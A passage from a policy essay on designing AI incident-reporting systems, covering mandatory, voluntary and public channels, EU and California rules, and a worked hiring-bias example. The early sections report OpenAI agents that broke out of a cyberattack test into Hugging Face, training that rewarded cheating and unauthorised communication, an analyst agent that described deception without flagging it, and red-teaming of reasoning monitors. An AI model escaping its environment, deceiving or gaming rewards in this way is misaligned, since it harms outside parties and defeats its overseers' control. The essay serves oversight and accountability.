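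The investigation also left open whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had said in July that investigators of such questions need to be able to run the models involved, search the training data and, ideally, test what happens when part of that data is removed. METR could do none of this with the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the break-in. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was sensible containment, but it prevented the experiments most likely to reveal the cause. OpenAI's report says that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication, but METR could not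 test this explanation.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on analyst agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One analyst agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR did not catch the analyst agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using a different company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check.

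OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR also admits it worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, objected that the report "would not have been called independent in any other industry". That seems too dismissive of the findings, several of which were awkward for OpenAI, but the reader is right about the arrangement because METR's access to the next incident depends on the company's goodwill.

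Members of Congress have since asked some of the questions that METR could not. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Capitol Releases (2026) published another congressional letter, which included a question about whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

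### Making independent investigations compulsory

The EU's rules leave the investigation to the provider. GovAI points out that they do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. California's SB 53 requires even less, because it does not oblige anyone to investigate the cause of an incident or correct it.

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan fixes for the failures, and someone would check that they had made them. GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to establish whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's, so it could not have told an investigator which company's logs to secure.

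Independent investigations are slow and expensive, so a law would have to reserve them for a few cases. A METR report in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A regulator could choose the cases, the investigator and the questions, and settle disputes about redactions. The company could then still protect its secrets, but it could not exclude its own safeguards from the investigation.

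### From a report to a new test or safeguard

OpenAI's response to the break-in shows what a report can change. The company blocked the cyberattack test from running and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. That model was never a public product, but OpenAI took a similar step with a product in 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

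The investigation also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anyone reusing the test could remove or repair them, which would probably do more to prevent a repeat than closing another hole in the software.

OpenAI then created a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This suggests that running the models without those protections contributed a great deal to the incident. But a test built from one incident is best at detecting a repeat of it, so developers still need open-ended testing.

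The main new safeguard is broader automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This addresses June's mistake of letting the test continue after an alert. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

That claim concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied closely. A better check is to let outsiders attack the system. In October, according to METR's list of publications, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator could ask for a test like this before closing a case.

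### What to publish

Other developers may learn very little from California's yearly summaries, which are due from January 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from the public records law, and the state legislature barred the summaries from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A summary might contain little more than the number of incidents the state reviewed, which would not help anyone prevent further incidents.

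Publishing the details of an incident helps other companies, which often have the same weaknesses. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through a commercial software product that other organisations also use. Publication also lets the public judge whether the company and the regulator responded properly. But attackers could copy the method, and publication raises the same fears of competitors and lawsuits that discourage voluntary reports. Companies that expect their reports to be published may tell the regulator less.

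Much of this conflict is about timing and particular details. OpenAI told the software's maker about the first flaw on 6 July, helped it check the repairs and published its technical report about seven weeks after the warning. An agency could likewise warn those at risk immediately and publish once they have had time to protect themselves.

Publishers can also show readers where something is missing. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. SB 53 already requires developers that redact their published safety documents to say what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the originals for five years. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to incident reports.

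### When reporters never hear back

People who report a problem and hear nothing may reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time. Suppose a hospital's AI tool makes 100 dangerous mistakes every quarter, and nurses report 60 of them in the first. If nobody replies and the number of reports halves each quarter, the next three totals are 30, 15 and about 8. The tool is as dangerous as before, but reports have fallen by 87%, and the agency may believe that the problem is nearly solved.

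SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who use their anonymous reporting channels, but it does not require the Office of Emergency Services to reply to members of the public. The mother in Utah who complained to the FTC about ChatGPT had a similar problem, because the agency does not resolve individual complaints.

NASA sends pilots proof that they filed a report and publishes anonymised extracts from the reports in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*. An AI agency could send an automatic receipt with the incident number, then a short message when it decides what to do, even if that is nothing. Anonymous reporters could use the number to look up the result. A single public notice would be enough for a fault that hundreds of people have reported.

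Replying to people who report harms can also help an agency learn that a correction has failed. If the agency tells the methotrexate patient that the provider fixed the chatbot on 17 March, and a relative gets the same wrong answer in April, the family will know that the fix didn't work and where to report it.

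## Choosing and combining the channels

A patient's relative can report that a pharmacy's chatbot is still giving the wrong dose, but only the provider can look up why, and one of its engineers may have warned a manager weeks earlier. An agency that relied on only one channel, whether mandatory, voluntary or citizen, would probably miss some of this information.

| | Mandatory | Voluntary | Citizen |
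|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees first | Events in a company's own logs and tests | Mistakes, near misses and flaws that insiders and researchers notice | What happens to people after a system answers or judges them |
| Detail | Good on the system, often poor on the victim | Good, especially if staff can ask questions | Good on the harm, poor on the system |
| Speed | Hours to weeks after the company recognises the event | Days to months, with no deadline | Hours for visible faults, months or years for slow harm |
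| Coverage | Good for events that anyone can check, but only at the companies the law names | People and companies that trust the scheme | Anyone in principle; in practice, people who know that AI was involved |
| Reliability | Checkable facts in cautious wording | Informed, but one side of the story | Very mixed |
| Cost | High for companies; the agency needs enforcement staff | Moderate; the agency needs expert analysts | Cheap to file, expensive to sort |
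| Main incentive problem | Companies read the threshold narrowly | Reporters fear dismissal or lawsuits, and companies can free-ride | Reporting brings little reward, and publicity distorts the numbers |
| Harms nobody listed | Weak without an open category | Good | Best, if somebody reads the free text |

If an agency could run only one channel, the choice would depend on which harm it feared most. When an AI agent escapes from a test, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs, so mandatory reporting is hard to replace. When chatbots slowly drew users into delusions in 2025, the first reports came from citizens, and they probably would again.

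### CSET's case for a hybrid system

In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed that the United States run all three channels under one "federated" framework. A single authority would set the minimum information that every report must contain, and agencies could add questions for their own fields. A hospital regulator might ask about the patient's diagnosis and a transport agency about the weather, but reports to both would describe the AI system and the harm in the same way. The proposal also includes an independent investigation agency and an automatic recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that could save a snapshot of a model's technical data during an incident.

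The evidence comes from health care, transport and cybersecurity. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the state. The ratio of 63 to 1 probably exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the Joint Commission's system was for events that led to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York seems to have counted a wider range.

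Making reporting mandatory did not make the data consistent either. More than half the states based their mandatory systems on the same list of serious events, but some changed the list, which makes their figures hard to combine. This is the best argument for having every system collect the same minimum fields.

In transport, Dixon and Frase compare 42 crashes that NHTSA investigated between 2016 and 2021 with 522 that it recorded in less than two years after its 2021 order on crash reporting. The order surely explains some of the increase, but the earlier figure counts only crashes that the agency chose to investigate, the later one counts all the reports it received, and more cars had automated driving features by then.

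In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards to legal duties with deadlines, such as 36 hours for banks. This shows that officials had lost confidence in purely voluntary reporting, but not that the new duties worked.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite research by Kesari on that point in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the key too. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These figures are more persuasive than the hospital figures because they measure harm to consumers rather than the number of reports.

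### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe a system in terms of seven choices, which the table applies to two channels that an AI law might create.

| Design choice | Reports a regulator requires from companies | Confidential reports from engineers |
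|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, to a regulator | Employees, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security and rights | The same |
| How far the risk has developed | Harm and specified near misses | Hazards, near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | The regulator knows the company | Only the receiving body knows the reporter |
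| What happens afterwards | Investigation, orders and fines | Warnings and lessons without names |

An agency should first choose the purpose of its reporting system, because most other choices follow from it. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, since an engineer who expects a fine will not voluntarily report a mistake. They suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system.

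*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that European aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting under EU Regulation 376/2014. The regulation requires the removal of identifying details and takes a non-punitive approach to reporters. The paper suggests a similar approach for providers under Article 73 of the AI Act. It would be easier to protect an individual engineer this way than a company, because a company that could escape penalties by reporting would have less reason to prevent the harm.

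The body that receives reports should suit their purpose. In the nine industries, regulators usually handle mandatory reports from companies and reports from the public. Bodies without regulatory powers usually handle voluntary reports from companies and employees, as NASA does for pilots. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad.

California's Office of Emergency Services is somewhere in between. It leaves enforcement to the Attorney General but may share reports with other parts of government, so a frontier developer has little reason to consider it neutral. That is acceptable for mandatory reports, but an engineer who wants to admit a mistake needs another channel.

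Having a neutral body collect reports does not guarantee that people will submit them. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, because developers are reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions. These are good reasons not to make a copy of NASA's system the main reporting channel for AI.

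### What to require and what to invite

Bommasani and colleagues would start with a tightly defined set of mandatory reports and widen it after reviewing the reports received. Others would require reports of every incident and near miss because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, some harms look trivial individually but are severe in total. A small mandatory list seems the better start if it lists events that anyone can check and includes an open category. Companies can report totals for common, minor events, which answers much of the argument for a wider duty.

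Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing a model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary. This would encourage testing, but it seems a mistake because a developer could earn the exemption even when its tests had missed something. OpenAI's tests of its flattering ChatGPT update, for example, looked good. Shorter reporting forms would be a safer reward for developers that test well.

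The voluntary channel should accept reports of everything outside the mandatory list. Abraham and colleagues suggest encouraging companies to disclose near misses by protecting them from liability or giving them credit for good faith. In one survey of health care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain their reports. They were stating their intentions, so the real effect could be smaller. Dixon and Frase also argue that offering a voluntary channel may reduce resistance to the mandatory one.

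### Letting the public in

People usually complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If people behave the same way with AI, a pharmacy that uses a chatbot will hear from far more patients than the agency or the model's developer will, and a government portal will miss most complaints however good its form is. The law should therefore require deployers to accept complaints about harm and pass serious ones on.

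The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a useful model for a single public form for people who do approach the government. It takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each to the right agency. An AI portal could send a report of a wrong dose to the drug regulator and one about a rejected loan to the banking regulator. It could also return billing complaints to the company to keep them out of the queue.

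Extra channels are useful even when most of their reports repeat what is already known. About 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic service staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that the FAA already had from other sources. An AI agency could expect similar additions from hospitals or employers, although people are much more likely to notice that they have hit a bird than that software has misjudged them.

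### A central record or separate agencies

The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, recommended sending reports of the most concrete and severe harms to existing regulators. Those regulators know their fields and can already issue orders. Bommasani and colleagues likewise argue that existing powers can deal with many AI risks, and that agencies with the relevant expertise should see the reports.

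Dixon and Frase object that some reports will fall outside every agency's remit. A chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice, for example, belongs to none of them. They also object to the committee's emphasis on tangible harm, which leaves out biased decisions. Separate systems can also duplicate one another. Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlap.

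The two positions are compatible if a central office receives and links the reports while the sector agencies investigate and act. The office would need authority over the common fields and incident numbers, but not expertise in products such as brain scanners. It would also need to keep any report that no agency accepts, since many such reports would be the clearest sign of a gap in the law.

Estimates of the cost vary. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments can build up reporting gradually without a large new agency. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. That system covers critical infrastructure across the whole economy, so a duty limited to frontier developers would cost much less. A public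 portal for every AI product could cost a lot if people had to read each report closely.

The office also has to decide who can see which parts of a report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends different levels of detail for the public, for researchers reproducing an incident and for courts. To protect privacy, standard reports would contain no narrative text, only categories broad enough that several reports fall into each. That is sensible for a public dataset, but the original reports should include narrative text, because new harms tend to appear first in people's own descriptions. The office could keep those descriptions for its analysts and the agencies, and publish only the categories.

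US pesticide reports pass through local, state and national systems, and the lower levels can forward only what is useful elsewhere. This filtering works less well for AI, because a local office that sees one odd automated rejection cannot know whether 50 other offices have seen one too. So local offices should at least forward the basic fields of every report.

### Accepting another government's reports

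In the United States, Congress may override state rules before it has built a federal reporting channel. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws. A separate House bill would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). If an override covered incident reporting and took effect before a federal reporting duty, California would stop receiving reports before any federal office started receiving them. Congress could prevent this by keeping state duties in force until a federal duty begins, and by having copies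 of the federal reports sent to the states after that.

California, New York and the EU could accept the same first notice, which a developer would send to all three by the earliest deadline. Each government would then apply its own definition of an incident. Under this system, when OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, California would have received the same notice, even though the state later said the event did not meet its threshold. Companies could fairly object to sending secrets to a government with weaker confidentiality rules, so the shared notice should contain only basic facts.

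Many countries have no mandatory incident reports to share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious incident reporting and found that 78 confirmed that no rule existed. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI but only two on reporting. Such countries could begin by asking companies for copies of the reports they send to the EU. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. A similar condition for AI would exclude most of these countries when they have the most to learn.

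### Objections to a combined system

Companies complain about filing the same facts several times, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that fragmented procedures cause "reporting fatigue". Three channels with unconnected forms would make this worse. A common form and incident number would remove much of the repetition, but companies would still have to answer different follow-up questions.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that broad criteria risk "drowning signal in noise", and Wei and Heim warn about ordinary product complaints. Software can sort many of these trivial reports, and a short list of incidents that must be reported limits the rest. But an agency that opens a public portal without paying people to read the reports will miss serious ones among the trivial ones.

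Wei and Heim cite research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods which found that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that a court will see them. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because a reporting law could then reduce what investigators learn. Keeping the report itself out of court would help, and so would a legal duty to preserve logs, with a penalty for destroying them. However, engineers could still avoid creating a written record by phoning instead of emailing.

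*A false sense of safety.* Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars call disclosure that changes nothing "transparency washing". A government might also cite a low number of reports as proof that AI is safe, even if few people know about the portal. The agency can make such a claim harder to defend by publishing how many companies have never reported, how many reports led to a correction and which harms its channels cannot detect.

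Mengesha and colleagues criticise US state laws for covering only a handful of frontier developers, and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, while most AI systems in use fall outside any reporting framework. The opposite concern is that thousands of everyday complaints will distract staff from the few events that could lead to a disaster. Wei and Heim found that national and international systems in other industries concentrate on severe incidents and those that predict greater risks.

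Separate queues with separate staff would address much of both concerns. A report of an escaped agent would not have to wait behind 1,000 complaints about chatbots, and staff would still read those complaints while others dealt with the escape. The two queues would still compete for money, and frontier models could easily get all of it because their worst cases are so bad. Social media, an example Stanford HAI gives, is a warning against that. Platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers reacted only after harms to mental health had become a crisis.

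### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose 200 employers use the same software to screen job applicants, and it passes 30% of applicants in every age group to a recruiter. After an update on 4 May, it still passes 30% of applicants under 50 but only 18% of those 50 or older. Each employer gets about 20 applications a month from the older group, so its recruiters now see about four of them instead of six. Even at the old 30% rate, four or fewer would pass in about a quarter of months, so no single employer has much reason to suspect a problem.

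By early August, the three channels have recorded very little.

| Channel | What it recorded | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Nothing | The provider does not collect ages, so it has not noticed a breach |
| Voluntary | One recruiter's confidential report that shortlists have looked younger since the May update | Whether other employers have the same problem |
| Citizen | 12 complaints of age discrimination against nine employers | Any mention of the software |

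Under the EU's draft guidance, one applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool would not trigger a report, and SB 53 does not cover this kind of harm. The European Commission's template could also hinder reporting. Sidhu and colleagues note that it focuses on harm to users, and the user of a hiring tool is the employer, not the applicant.

A central office that holds both the complaints and the recruiter's report can ask the nine employers which software they use. Seven name the same product. If one employer in ten uses it, the office would expect about one user among the nine, and the chance of seven or more is about three in a million. This is only a signal, because large employers may both prefer the product and attract more complaints, but the recruiter's report gives the office a date to check.

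The office removes the recruiter's name and employer from the case, keeps the product and the date, and passes it to the equality regulator, which can demand records. Because 200 employers use the software, these details don't identify the recruiter, though similar details might identify an engineer at a frontier developer. If the law had barred the confidential scheme from sharing even these details, nobody would have connected the complaints with the update.

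The regulator obtains the scores from the provider and the ages from the employers' equality-monitoring forms, and the gap becomes obvious. The provider then finds that the update marks down any CV that lists a degree without a year. Many older applicants leave out the year to avoid age discrimination.

In three months the tool has rejected 9,840 of 12,000 older applicants. At the old rate it would have rejected 8,400, so about 1,440 people lost a chance they should have had. The provider can find most of them by running the rejected applications through the repaired version. The employers can then contact them, although many of the jobs will already be filled.

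A duty to report pass rates by age every quarter could have revealed the gap even if nobody had complained. This would depend on employers sharing applicants' ages with the provider, and on older applicants being willing to give their age on a monitoring form after leaving it off their CVs.
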